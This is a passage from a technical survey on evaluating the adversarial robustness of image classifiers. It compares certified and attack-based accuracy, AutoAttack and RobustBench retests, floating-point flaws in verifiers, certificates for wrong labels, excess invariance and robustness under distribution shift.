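| Small | 0.3 | 77.30 | 74.21 | 64.97 |
| Large | 0.3 | 80.30 | 75.81–75.88 | 58.02 |
| Small | 0.4 | 60.78 | 51.02 | 37.51 |

At 0.3, the large network is about 1.6 points more robust than the small one. The attack ranks them in the same order but gives the large network nearly twice that lead. The earlier certificates reverse the order, putting the small network 7 points ahead.

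PGD missed counterexamples for 0.3 percent of the test images at a permitted perturbation size of 0.1, and for almost 10 percent at 0.4. Tjeng and colleagues found that it fails mostly on images whose nearest counterexample lies just inside the limit. They point out that someone could make a network look robust under PGD by training it to have as many counterexamples as possible at that distance.

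Certified scores can also improve for reasons unrelated to robustness. In another network, Tjeng and colleagues zeroed the smallest 80 percent of weights in the first layer and the smallest 25 percent in the second. Certified accuracy rose from 69.2 to 81.7 percent because the solver timed out on 3 percent of the images, down from 16 percent. The share of images without a known counterexample fell slightly, from 85.6 to 85.0 percent.

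### Certified against attacked accuracy on larger networks

Exact answers are rarely available for larger networks, but certified and attacked accuracy together bracket the true share of robust images.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* gives such brackets for three training methods, using the same seven-layer network design, verifier and attack (AutoAttack). In each method, a network learns from an adversarially trained teacher while also training on interval bounds. The network learns to match the teacher's outputs in AD-CERT and RSLAD-CERT, and the teacher's internal features in CC-DIST. Each cell gives the range from certified accuracy to accuracy under attack, in percent.

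| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | 65.20–68.38 | 35.60–36.46 | 27.68–30.68 |
| RSLAD-CERT | 64.36–68.27 | 35.19–36.50 | 27.14–30.90 |
| CC-DIST | 59.80–69.97 | 34.55–35.69 | 23.57–32.66 |

On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy rank the methods in opposite orders. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-DIST ranks first in accuracy under attack and last in certified accuracy. The ranges within each column all overlap, so none of the nine pairwise comparisons is settled. The closest is AD-CERT against CC-DIST at 8/255, where the ranges overlap by 0.09 percentage points, or 9 images.

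The conflict comes partly from how much weight training gives to the interval bounds. When the researchers lowered that weight for AD-CERT on Tiny ImageNet, attacked accuracy kept rising, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply. The two scores can therefore rank two versions of the same method in opposite orders. The settings in the table were also chosen for AD-CERT. De Palma, who developed CC-DIST, reported that it reached a certified accuracy of 64.60 percent at 2/255 with a different teacher, almost 5 points higher than in this comparison.

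Sometimes the bracket does show which model is more robust. On digits with changes of up to 0.3, the AD-CERT network's certified accuracy was 93.98 percent, higher than the teacher's attacked accuracy of 93.83 percent. The AD-CERT network is therefore robust on more of these test images, and no future attack can change that. Certified accuracy alone would have greatly exaggerated the difference, because the teacher's certified accuracy was about zero, while the two networks' attacked accuracies differ by less than one point.

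### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Most published rankings rely on attacks alone, and for years these rankings were easy to overturn. A developer would report a defence's high accuracy against a standard attack, and other researchers would then study the defence and design an attack to get around it. Carlini and colleagues report that seven defences accepted at a single leading conference in 2018 were defeated this way.

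Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack so that every defence would face the same test, with no settings for its developer to choose. It combines four attacks, and an image counts as broken if any of them succeeds:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and tries to raise the usual training loss
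- the same method with a different loss, aimed in turn at the nine most likely wrong classes
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients

The second loss avoids a problem caused by the way computers round numbers. Suppose a model's three highest outputs are 10, 8 and 4, which gives its top class a confidence of about 88 percent. Multiplying all outputs by 100 changes no prediction, but the computer now rounds the confidence to exactly 1. The gradient of the usual loss becomes zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. The second loss divides one gap between outputs by another. In its simplest form, it divides the gap between first and second place by the gap between first and third. This ratio is 2/6 before the multiplication and 200/600 after it, so scaling doesn't change it. On one CIFAR-10 model, the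 attack left accuracy at 79.67 percent with the usual loss and cut it to 41.16 percent with the second.

Croce and Hein retested 49 models from published papers. All but one were less accurate than the original paper had reported. Accuracy was more than 10 points lower for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for 8.

Retesting also changed the order of the models. For the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, the rank correlation between reported and retested accuracy is only 0.38. The two models with the highest reported accuracies, 68.7 and 66.9 percent, dropped to 36.45 and 26.93 percent, which put them 17th and 22nd. The original adversarially trained model from 2018 rose from 17th to 10th.

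Nine defences caused most of this disorder. They lost between 11 and 40 points, while the other 16 models lost less than 6 points each. Among those 16, the rank correlation is 0.96. Excluding the models that lost the most was bound to raise the correlation, but the gap between the two groups is wide. Different attacks seem to rank models similarly unless a defence blocks one of the attacks.

The RobustBench leaderboard, which uses AutoAttack, covered more than 120 defences by 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). It lists the best-known accuracy alongside the AutoAttack result because another attack may find counterexamples that AutoAttack misses. Croce and Hein, who developed AutoAttack, describe it as a minimum test, not the ultimate attack. AutoAttack was still the leaderboard's standard tool in September 2026, according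 to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

*FastAT Benchmark* (2026) points out that RobustBench entries differ in network design, training budget and use of computer-generated training images. Any of these differences could explain a high rank, so it does not prove that a training method is better.

AutoAttack, the leaderboard's test, is also too strong to rank models that had no adversarial training. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compared image classifiers on many qualities, it pushed nearly all such models below 10 percent accuracy, so the study used weaker attacks instead. Two training set-ups seemed to improve robustness to the weaker attacks but made no difference under AutoAttack. The apparent gains were not statistically significant, so they are only weak evidence that the two tests give different results.

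### How stable an attack-based ranking is

Even with AutoAttack fixed, the ranking depends on the test images and on how much the attack may change them. Li and colleagues checked both when they developed GREAT Score. On 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, they found a rank correlation of 0.9485 between the rankings at change sizes 0.3 and 0.7. For the paper's 17 models, this means a model typically moved one or two places. The ranking of a more varied set of models can change much more, as when adversarial training fell from first to last in Risse and colleagues' comparison.

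Changing the images had a larger effect. Li and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 500 computer-generated images and got a rank correlation of only 0.73 with RobustBench, which uses real images. One model dropped from 2nd to 11th. Judging by their names, the two models that rose to the top were trained with images from a diffusion model, which may have given them an advantage on artificial images. With only 500 images, some of the changes in rank are probably noise.

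For ImageNet, Li and colleagues drew 10,000 of the 50,000 test images at random, 100 times over. The resulting AutoAttack rankings had an average correlation of 0.907 (± 0.0256) with the ranking on all the images. They conclude that a small test set makes AutoAttack's ranking unstable. However, if they used the same five models as in the rest of their ImageNet tests, swapping two adjacent models gives a correlation of exactly 0.9, and the published average and spread are only possible if 93 trials had a single swap and 7 matched perfectly. Random sampling can't easily cause this, because a random sample should agree with the full set at least half the time, even when two models are almost tied. Some other difference between the two tests, such as the attack settings, is a more likely cause.

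Researchers with small budgets often shorten the test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the test images, cut the number of attack steps from 100 to 40 and left out FAB. Its accuracies were about half a point higher than RobustBench's. That difference is enough to reorder models with close scores, such as two of the CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein retested, which are only 0.03 points apart.

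### The same attack in different software

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, with at most 2,000 passes through the model per image. It gave each implementation an optimality score, which is 100 percent if the implementation matches the smallest successful change found by any attack on every image, and 0 if it never succeeds within the range tested. No implementation reached 100 percent.

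The same attack's score could vary widely between software libraries. On ImageNet, in the straight-line (L2) norm, APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD, scored 95.9 percent in one library and 36.2 percent in its inventors' code. The two used different default losses. On CIFAR-10, in the sum (L1) norm, the inventors' code scored 90.9 percent, while a third library scored about 26 percent. That library restarted the attack five times instead of once, which used up the budget before the attack could try smaller changes.

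Differences this large could decide a comparison of models. Suppose a model has 80 percent ordinary accuracy, the best attacks reduce its accuracy to zero at a distance of 1, and the average smallest change they find is 0.30, with misclassified images counted as zero. An implementation with 96 percent optimality would give an average of 0.32, and one with 36 percent would give 0.62. Two companies with such models could both truthfully say they used APGD, but one model would appear almost twice as robust as the other.

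Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors that made some attacks crash. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) explains that researchers can add new attacks to their benchmark without rerunning the old ones. The best-known distances can therefore shrink over time, but they are still only upper bounds on the true distances. An attack with a score near 100 percent may be far from optimal on a model that resists every attack in the collection.

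### Different kinds of score on the same models

The CERScore and CLEVER ranked three ImageNet networks in the same order, but three networks are too few to be informative. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) applied three measures to 18 ImageNet models: CLEVER and the distances found by two attacks, a repeated gradient attack in the largest-coordinate norm and Carlini and Wagner's attack in the straight-line norm. All three measures showed the same broad trend of more accurate models being less robust.

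The size of the effect depends on the measure. Su and colleagues fitted a line for each measure through six models with the best trade-offs between accuracy and robustness. By these lines, AlexNet, the oldest and least accurate of the six, is about 3 times as robust as NASNet, the most accurate, on the first measure, 6 or 7 times as robust on the second, and only twice as robust on CLEVER. The lines also give NASNet a CLEVER score more than twice its attack distance, which would be impossible if the score were a true lower bound.

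Part of the agreement may come from scaling. Su and colleagues divide straight-line distances, apparently including the CLEVER scores, by the number of pixels. This makes NASNet look more fragile, because its input images normally have about twice as many pixels as AlexNet's. Without the division, the two models' fitted CLEVER scores would be roughly equal. The first measure is not divided this way, so scaling alone does not explain the trend.

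Su and colleagues also recorded a fourth measure, how often Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded when it had to make the wrong class win by a fixed margin. This measure failed because networks produce outputs on different scales, so a fixed margin is harder to reach on some than on others. At a large margin, the attack's success rate against one small MobileNet was close to zero, which would suggest that the model was very robust, but by distance it was among the most fragile.

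*Auto-ART* (2026) compares AutoAttack with RDI, a faster score that doesn't require an attack. On ten leading CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, the two scores had a Kendall's rank correlation of 0.82, which means they ranked 41 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order. But all ten models had already done well under AutoAttack, so the test can't show whether RDI would also expose a defence that blocks only some attacks.

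### Scores that agree and are wrong

Agreement between scores is weak evidence if the same flaw in a model can distort all of them. Two of the defences that Croce and Hein retested show how this happens. Zhang and Xu's 2020 defence had the highest reported accuracy of the 25 CIFAR-10 models, and Carmon and colleagues' 2019 model had the third highest. The table gives their accuracy in percent under each test.

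| Test | Zhang and Xu | Carmon |
|---|---|---|
| Original papers | 68.7 | 62.5 |
| Self-adjusting PGD, usual loss | 71.40 | 61.74 |
| Square Attack, no gradients | 66.88 | 66.63 |
| Self-adjusting PGD, new loss | 37.54 | 59.54 |
| All of AutoAttack | 36.45 | 59.53 |

Zhang and Xu's model wins the first three tests, even the one that doesn't use gradients. A tester who ran only those three would almost certainly have picked the wrong model.

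Attacks can overestimate a model's robust accuracy and certificates can underestimate it, so together they can prove that one model ranks above another. Croce and Hein tested nine digit classifiers with changes of up to 0.3 to each pixel. The best classifier under AutoAttack kept 93.96 percent accuracy and has a certified accuracy of 93.32 percent. None of the other eight kept more than 92.83 percent under attack, which proves that the best classifier ranks first on that test set, though the order of the others could still change.

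## What a valid certificate leaves unprotected

The certificates that determined which digit classifier ranked first support only the claim that the prediction stays the same for every change up to a given size in a given norm. A certified model can still give wrong answers or fail under a different kind of change. It can also keep the same answer when it should change it, and the software that runs it may not match the mathematics of the proof.

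### Certified and wrong

Outside a test set, nobody has the correct labels, so a certificate for a wrong answer looks the same as one for a right answer.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, set out to produce valid certificates for wrong labels. Most attacks look for the smallest change that flips the prediction, so they end up just past the decision boundary, where any certificate has a tiny radius. The Shadow Attack allows large changes if they are smooth and don't shift the colours much, so the picture still looks natural. Against a smoothed classifier, it looks for an image whose noisy copies nearly all get the same wrong label. In one example, an ImageNet photograph had a certified radius of 0.13, and its altered copy got a wrong label with a radius of 0.24.

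Both certificates can be valid. Inputs with different predictions can't have overlapping certified regions, so the altered copy must be at least 0.13 + 0.24 = 0.37 from the original, outside the range of either certificate.

The table gives the average certified radius of unaltered images and of altered images with a wrong label.

| Data | Noise | Unaltered | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
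| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues' claim that the altered images get larger radii on average holds on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet at the two higher noise levels, where the radii are 38 percent smaller. The ImageNet attack tried only 10 of the 999 possible wrong classes, so a longer search might have done better.

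They also attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with interval bounds. For changes of up to 2/255, the larger networks certified a correct label for 46 percent of unaltered images on average, and a wrong label for 50 percent of altered ones. At 8/255, the figures were 29 and 33 percent. (The paper's text gives a rate of roughly 15 percent for altered images at 2/255, but its own table shows about 50.)

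Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate alone contains no information about whether someone has manipulated the input. Manipulated inputs may tend to have smaller radii, but the researchers note that no theory guarantees this, and the CIFAR-10 results above show the opposite tendency.

A certificate does rule out a successful attack if something limits how much the attacker can change the image, as Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) prove in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*. Suppose an attacker can change an image by at most 0.2, and the image that arrives has a certified radius of 0.24. The original is within 0.2 of it, so the model would have given the original the same label. The attack didn't change the label, although the label may have been wrong from the start. Cullen and colleagues accept this reasoning. The Shadow Attack doesn't contradict it, because the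 altered photograph was at least 0.37 from the original. The theorem is useful only where something other than the certificate keeps the attacker within the limit, and an attacker who supplies the whole image has no such limit.

A published radius can also help an attacker, since it reveals at least how far away the nearest counterexample must be. In *Et Tu Certifications* (2023), Cullen and colleagues describe an attack that uses the radius to skip the region where no counterexample can exist. It found the smallest adversarial change 74 percent more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10 percent. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to trusted users, but that won't stop anyone who has the model's weights and can compute the certificate independently. The certificate only makes existing counterexamples easier to find, and a tester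 could use the same attack to get tighter upper bounds on the distance to the nearest one.

### One norm at a time

Suppose an image has d values and a certified radius of r in the straight-line norm. An attacker who may change each value by up to t makes the longest possible change by using the full t everywhere. The length of that change is √(t² + t² + … + t²) = t√d. The certificate covers every such change only if t√d is at most r, so the guaranteed change per value is:

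t = r / √d

For a radius of 0.5, this gives:

| Data | Values per image | √d | Guaranteed change per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 2.3/255 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 388 | 0.33/255 |

The ImageNet guarantee doesn't cover changing every value in the image by even one brightness level (1/255). That would require a radius of 388/255, or 1.52.

The conversion is no kinder in the other direction. If a model is certified for changes of up to 2/255 per value, the guaranteed straight-line radius is also only 2/255, or 0.008, because an attacker can spend the whole distance on one value. Cullen and colleagues give the rule for any pair of norms. A radius r in the ℓp norm guarantees a radius in the ℓq norm of

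min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) · r

where 1/q is zero for the largest-coordinate norm. A straight-line radius of 0.5 carries over unchanged to the sum norm, for example, since adding up the separate changes never gives less than the straight-line length.

These figures give the largest perturbation the proof covers, but the model may withstand much larger ones. Converting one model's radius into the norm of another model's certificate therefore puts the first model at a disadvantage.

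Some changes that people would barely notice are very large in every common norm. Switching one colour value of one pixel from zero to full has a straight-line length of 1, twice the radius in the table. A faint sticker of 10 by 10 pixels that changes each of its 300 colour values by 0.3 has a length of 5.2. In a black image with a white line 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide, moving the line sideways by one pixel changes 40 values completely, which gives a length of 6.3. Rotations and natural corruptions such as fog and blur also produce very large changes.

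Mangal and colleagues list real objects that have fooled models, including glasses that defeat face recognition and patches that make a vehicle's model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. They argue that norm-based methods can be adapted. For example, a rotation is described by its angle, so researchers can use similar techniques to certify a range of angles. They also argue that nobody can write down a formula for "looks the same to a person". A second model could measure similarity, but an attacker could fool it too.

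This is a good reason for researchers to keep working with norms, but a certificate still covers only the family of changes it was proved for. Each new family needs its own proof, and an attacker can choose one the developer left out.

### Too stable

A larger certified radius is an improvement only if the correct answer stays the same within that radius. The extreme case is the classifier that always gives one answer, which can reach any average certified radius. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found that classifiers that score well on ordinary tests can also keep the same answer when the correct one changes.

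The researchers altered images of handwritten digits until people saw a different digit, while keeping the changes within the limits that the models were meant to resist. With pixel values from 0 to 1, these limits were 0.3 and 0.4 per pixel. The larger limit allows large changes, such as turning black into a grey of 0.4 and white into a grey of 0.6. For each of 100 random test digits, a program searched for a similar image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and then changed the test digit's pixels to match that image as closely as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor.

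Forty people then labelled the results, mixed in with unaltered digits. The table shows how often at least 70 percent of them agreed on a new digit.

| Limit per pixel | Altered by program | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues ran these images through a classifier proven to be at least 87 percent accurate under changes of up to 0.4. On the program's images at that limit, the classifier kept the original label 96 percent of the time, but its label matched people's only 63 percent of the time. On the 50 images altered by hand, its label matched people's 12 percent of the time. The proof is correct, but it treats the original label as the right one even when the altered image shows something else.

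This undermines rankings by certified accuracy. A classifier that always agreed with people would have to change its answer on 88 percent of the hand-altered digits, so at 0.4 it could be certified on at most 12 percent of the originals. It would rank far below the classifier with 87 percent. The problem is already present at 0.3, the usual size for digits, where a classifier that agreed with people could be certified on at most about 74 percent. The sample was small, so the true limit could be 10 points higher or lower, but leading digit classifiers have certified accuracies above 93 percent at that size. They can only have reached those scores by giving the same answer before and after changes that would lead people to a different one.

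Ordinary training did better on this test. With a change size of 0.3, the program produced 21 images in which people saw a new digit. A network with ordinary training gave the same label as people on a third of these images, and an adversarially trained network did so on none. Networks trained to resist larger changes generally matched people's labels less often.

Such models can still do well on the test set because its digits are all centred and upright, and in-between shapes rarely occur. Risse and colleagues measured a gap of 0.88 between the closest digits of different classes. A model can therefore give the same answer everywhere within 0.4 of each digit without contradicting any label in the data.

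The result also limits the main theorem used to defend certificates. Mangal and colleagues prove that expected accuracy can't fall below certified accuracy under any attack within the size limit. They assume that inputs with different labels are at least twice the limit apart and that the correct label never changes within the limit, and they describe both assumptions as mild. With a limit of 0.4, the digit images satisfy the first assumption, since those with different labels are at least 0.88 apart, but they fail the second. Certified accuracy was 87 percent, but accuracy on the hand-altered images was 12 percent.

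The simplest remedy is to choose a smaller perturbation size, though Tramèr and colleagues found some excess stability even in models trained to resist modest changes. Training on shifted and rotated digits made models agree with people more often, but those trained to resist large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

For photographs, this is mostly a future problem, because certified radii are still much smaller than the changes needed to replace one object with another. In two examples from the paper, replacing a bird with a pineapple and a crab with a strawberry took changes of length 19 and 22, while the best smoothing results stop at a radius of about 3. The gap is smaller in the largest-coordinate norm. The paper cites a pattern of size 16/255 that can make a cat look like a shower curtain print, and changes of 25/255 that fool people on CIFAR-10, where certified networks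 are usually tested at up to 8/255.

### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Most certificates are theorems about exact arithmetic, but computers make rounding errors, both when running the network and when running the verifier. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A network can perform millions of additions, and different software does them in a different order. Rounding can change the prediction for an input very close to a decision boundary, so a certificate that is valid in exact arithmetic can fail on a real computer.

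Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested Tjeng and colleagues' exact verifier. They darkened 64 certified images until each was only just certifiable, then ran the networks in five standard software implementations. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a counterexample inside the certified range. One implementation, which is faster but makes larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the failures, and the least affected one for 8. Whether a certificate holds can therefore depend on the software used to run the network, even when the weights are unchanged.

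Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found a nearby counterexample for each unaltered test image, then checked whether a verifier would certify the image as robust to a change of that size. An exact solver wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images (15.8 percent) on an ordinary digit network. Against randomized smoothing, the attack's success rate reached 21 percent, although smoothing allows for a failure probability of only 0.1 percent.

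Every test took place at the boundary of the certified range, where an error in the thirteenth decimal place can be enough to produce a counterexample, so these rates don't mean that one certificate in six is false. Jin and colleagues also measured the distances for neural networks in ordinary rounded arithmetic, so some of the counterexamples may lie slightly outside the certified range. For linear classifiers trained on digits, they repeated the attack with a strict upper bound on the distance, and the highest success rate dropped from 23 percent to 0.16 percent.

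Methods differ in how exposed they are to rounding errors. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) says that methods that propagate bounds through the network handle rounded arithmetic correctly, and warns that exact solvers may use shortcuts that break the guarantee. However, Jin and colleagues report 53 apparently false certificates in 2,078 attempts for β-CROWN, a bound-propagation method, though rounding in the measured distances may explain them. Voráček and Hein write in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2022) that rounding errors should have little effect on Lipschitz networks, because their design prevents small errors from growing.

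Errors this small would rarely change the ranking of two honestly built models. A dishonest developer is a bigger worry. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) presents networks for which the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues gave a completely wrong answer with each of three solvers. It also shows that a developer could add a hidden trigger to a normal network without the verifier detecting it.

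Voráček and Hein found an equally serious failure in smoothing. In a simple example, the usual procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 despite a counterexample at 0.8. They also prove that a classifier can have 100 percent certified accuracy at a radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images even though every image has a counterexample within 1. They compare the danger to the diesel scandal, in which carmakers' software detected emissions tests and behaved differently during them.

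No fixed safety margin subtracted from every radius is always enough, because rounding errors grow with the number of operations and the size of the values. Jin and colleagues describe linear classifiers for which a margin of 0.1 fails. They instead compute a lower and an upper limit at every step of the calculation and report the lower limit of the result, which cut the attack's success on random linear classifiers to zero. Jia and Rinard warn that such limits are valid only for particular ways of running the network, so a verifier's documentation should name the software that its results cover. They also suggest restricting networks to coarse numerical steps, which makes it possible to eliminate rounding errors.

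Zombori and colleagues found that very small random changes to the weights disable the attack in their particular networks, but they expect other numerical attacks to be possible. For smoothing, Voráček and Hein's corrected procedure takes almost no extra time on images, and its certificates for ordinary classifiers were nearly the same as the usual ones. Published smoothing scores for honestly built models are therefore probably about right.

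A certifier with a machine-checked proof can still issue false certificates if the proof assumes exact arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found false certificates from one such program on all three networks that its developers had used to evaluate it. The falsely certified distances were far too small to matter with 32-bit numbers, but some were large enough to be meaningful with 16-bit formats, which save memory and time. Murray then built a certifier that accounts for rounding and checked its underlying theory in a proof assistant. Certification remained practical on the digit and CIFAR-10 networks tested.

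### Are certificates worth having?

In a 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may currently provide "more security theater than actual security". Their best argument is that a manager who hears that a model is guaranteed robust may see no need for other protections, even though the guarantee covers only one norm and can't identify a manipulated input. A radius of 2 also means little to someone who doesn't know the data, since every ordinary input might lie within 2 of every other, or none might. Papers rarely compare how much computation different kinds of certificate require, so a buyer can't easily choose between them.

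The paper accepts the objection that partial protection is still better than none, but argues that false confidence is likely to cancel the benefit. It supports this prediction about how people behave with a comparison to differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that companies can turn into advertising, and calls for research on how the wording affects users.

Mangal and colleagues had argued for certificates two years earlier, based on the record of the alternative. Without a certificate, a developer can report only that known attacks have failed so far, and Croce and Hein's retests showed how often a better attack lowers the reported accuracy. A better attack can't invalidate a correct certificate. Mangal and colleagues treat resistance to tiny changes as a minimum requirement, because a model that fails on changes nobody can see is hard to trust with anything larger.

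They also argue that certified robustness need not reduce accuracy, contrary to common belief. If inputs with different labels are far enough apart, there is always a function that is accurate, robust and easy to certify from its Lipschitz constant. But they acknowledge that such a function may be hard to learn. Even LipNeXt labels far fewer ImageNet pictures correctly than the best ordinary classifiers. Several of the researchers develop Lipschitz networks, so they have a stake in the approach they recommend.

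The two sides disagree less about facts than their papers' titles suggest. Mangal and colleagues concede that certified defences are not widely used and that their practical impact is unclear. They call the usual attacker model both too weak and too strong, since real attackers needn't keep their changes small but often can't control every pixel. Cullen and colleagues don't question the mathematics. Neither paper has data showing whether real attackers stay within a norm limit or whether users trust certificates too much.

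Much of the remaining criticism concerns how certificates are described. The term "certified defence" suggests that a model is secure, whereas a buyer can check the claim that it is "certified stable for straight-line changes of up to 0.5". More precise wording would address the complaint about false confidence without new research, but certificates would still not cover stickers or rotations.

The objections also matter less for comparing models than for protecting them. Certified accuracy excludes wrong answers, so the Shadow Attack gives no reason to doubt a ranking on labelled test images. Excess stability is still a reason for doubt because it can put the worse model first.

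Cullen and colleagues also ask for certification software that outsiders can audit, and they point to OpenDP, an open project that checks the code and proofs of privacy tools. Murray's certifier is a step toward this, though its theory covers only fully connected networks with ReLU activations and changes measured in the Euclidean norm.

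## Whether scores predict accuracy on corrupted and shifted data

A certificate in one of the usual norms doesn't cover changes such as fog or a new camera. A robustness score could still be a useful guide to such conditions if models with better scores were also more accurate under them. Researchers call these conditions distribution shift, meaning that the data a model receives in use differs from the data it was tested on. They study it with two kinds of test set.

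Corrupted sets consist of ordinary test images with a fixed effect added. The standard ones are CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. Both sets cover 15 effects, including noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Natural-shift sets contain unaltered photographs from a different source. ImageNetV2, for example, comes from repeating the procedure used for ImageNet's original test set.

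There is fairly good evidence that a model's score on ordinary images predicts its score on shifted images, but the evidence that it predicts plain accuracy on shifted images, which matters more to most users, is weak.

### Certified radii in fog

In *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), a different group from the one that criticised the average certified radius, tested smoothed classifiers on corrupted images. They compared plain noise training with SmoothAdv and MACER, two methods designed to enlarge certified radii, all at noise 0.25. The table gives the average certified radius on CIFAR-10, with results for corrupted images averaged over all five severity levels.

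| Test images | Plain noise | SmoothAdv | MACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.461 | 0.519 | 0.539 |
| All 15 corruptions | 0.363 | 0.411 | 0.426 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.448 | 0.483 | 0.509 |
| Fog | 0.187 | 0.222 | 0.232 |
| Low contrast | 0.137 | 0.175 | 0.185 |

For each method, the average certified radius is 21 percent lower over all corruptions than on unaltered images. Fog lowers it by 57 to 59 percent and low contrast by 66 to 70 percent, while Gaussian noise, which resembles the training noise, barely changes it. The drop is larger on ImageNet, where the average radius with plain noise training falls from 0.600 to 0.256 over all corruptions and to 0.013 in fog.

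The certificates on foggy images are still valid, but they are small or the models classify fewer of these images correctly. Readers can't tell which from the figures, because the average counts misclassified images as zero and Sun and colleagues chose not to report plain accuracy. They conclude that these models are not ready for real-world use.

The same results suggest that the average radius on unaltered images can still help rank models on corrupted ones. MACER has the highest average radius on unaltered images and on 14 of the 15 corruptions (SmoothAdv leads by 0.001 on motion blur), and plain noise training is last on all 15. Sun and colleagues also tried ten training recipes that combine noise with other image alterations. Across those ten, the average radius on unaltered images has a rank correlation of 0.82 with the average on CIFAR-10-C and 0.88 with the average on a second set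 of ten corruptions.

AutoAugment, which uses automatically chosen image alterations, is one exception. On unaltered images, its average radius is smaller than that of plain noise training (0.411 against 0.461). It is larger on CIFAR-10-C (0.372 against 0.363) but smaller again on the second set (0.304 against 0.314). Sun and colleagues think AutoAugment did well on CIFAR-10-C because its alterations overlap with the corruptions there.

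### Why fog is worse than noise

Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves make up the broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves make up the fine detail. Random noise is equally strong at every frequency, but photographs contain little high-frequency content, so training on noisy images mainly makes a model robust to disturbances in fine detail. Fog and low contrast change the broad areas.

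Sun and colleagues checked this explanation by adding one wave at a time, with an L2 norm of 4, to the test images. The average certified radius stayed high for high-frequency waves but was below 0.3 for low and middle frequencies with every training method they used.

They blame the methods rather than the difficulty of the foggy images, since other models stay accurate on them. But they chose those models for their top results on CIFAR-10-C. Part of the fall may also be unavoidable at low contrast. Suppose two photographs of different classes are a distance of 2 apart. Cutting the contrast to 30 percent reduces that distance to 0.6, and no classifier that labels both correctly can have a certified radius above 0.3 for both.

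The proposed remedy, FourierMix, splits each training image into waves, randomly changes their strength and position, and mixes the result with moved or rotated copies of the image. An added penalty discourages the model from giving different answers to different versions of the same image. Together, these raise the average radius on CIFAR-10-C from 0.363 to 0.460.

An older consistency penalty reaches 0.439 without FourierMix, which accounts for 78 percent of the gain. On ImageNet-C, the older penalty raises the average from 0.256 to 0.395, and adding FourierMix raises it only to 0.399. FourierMix does help on ImageNet fog, where the radius rises from 0.013 to 0.041, but that is still close to zero. Adapting the plain-noise model to 500 corrupted images before certification makes its average slightly worse.

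Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) reported more hopeful results in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*. They trained models on several kinds of data, called domains, and found that robustness, whether measured by attacks or certified, carried over to a domain the models had not seen. How closely the new images resembled the old ones was a poor guide to how much robustness carried over. *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (2024) presents a method intended to improve certificates in new domains by training models to ignore features that only happen to accompany a class.

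Sun and colleagues expected networks certified by other methods to have the same weakness, but they tested only smoothing. For networks trained with interval bounds and similar methods, Mao and colleagues conclude that certified training "has the potential to improve" performance on shifted data. But on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a network with plain interval training starts out 24 points less accurate than an ordinary one, so its accuracy would have to fall 24 points less under shift to match it.

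### What ordinary accuracy already predicts

A model that does well on new photographs may simply be a better classifier. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separated this effect from robustness using 204 ImageNet models. They first fitted a line through the models that had no special robustness training, to predict accuracy on shifted images from accuracy on the usual test set. They then defined:

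effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − accuracy that the line predicts

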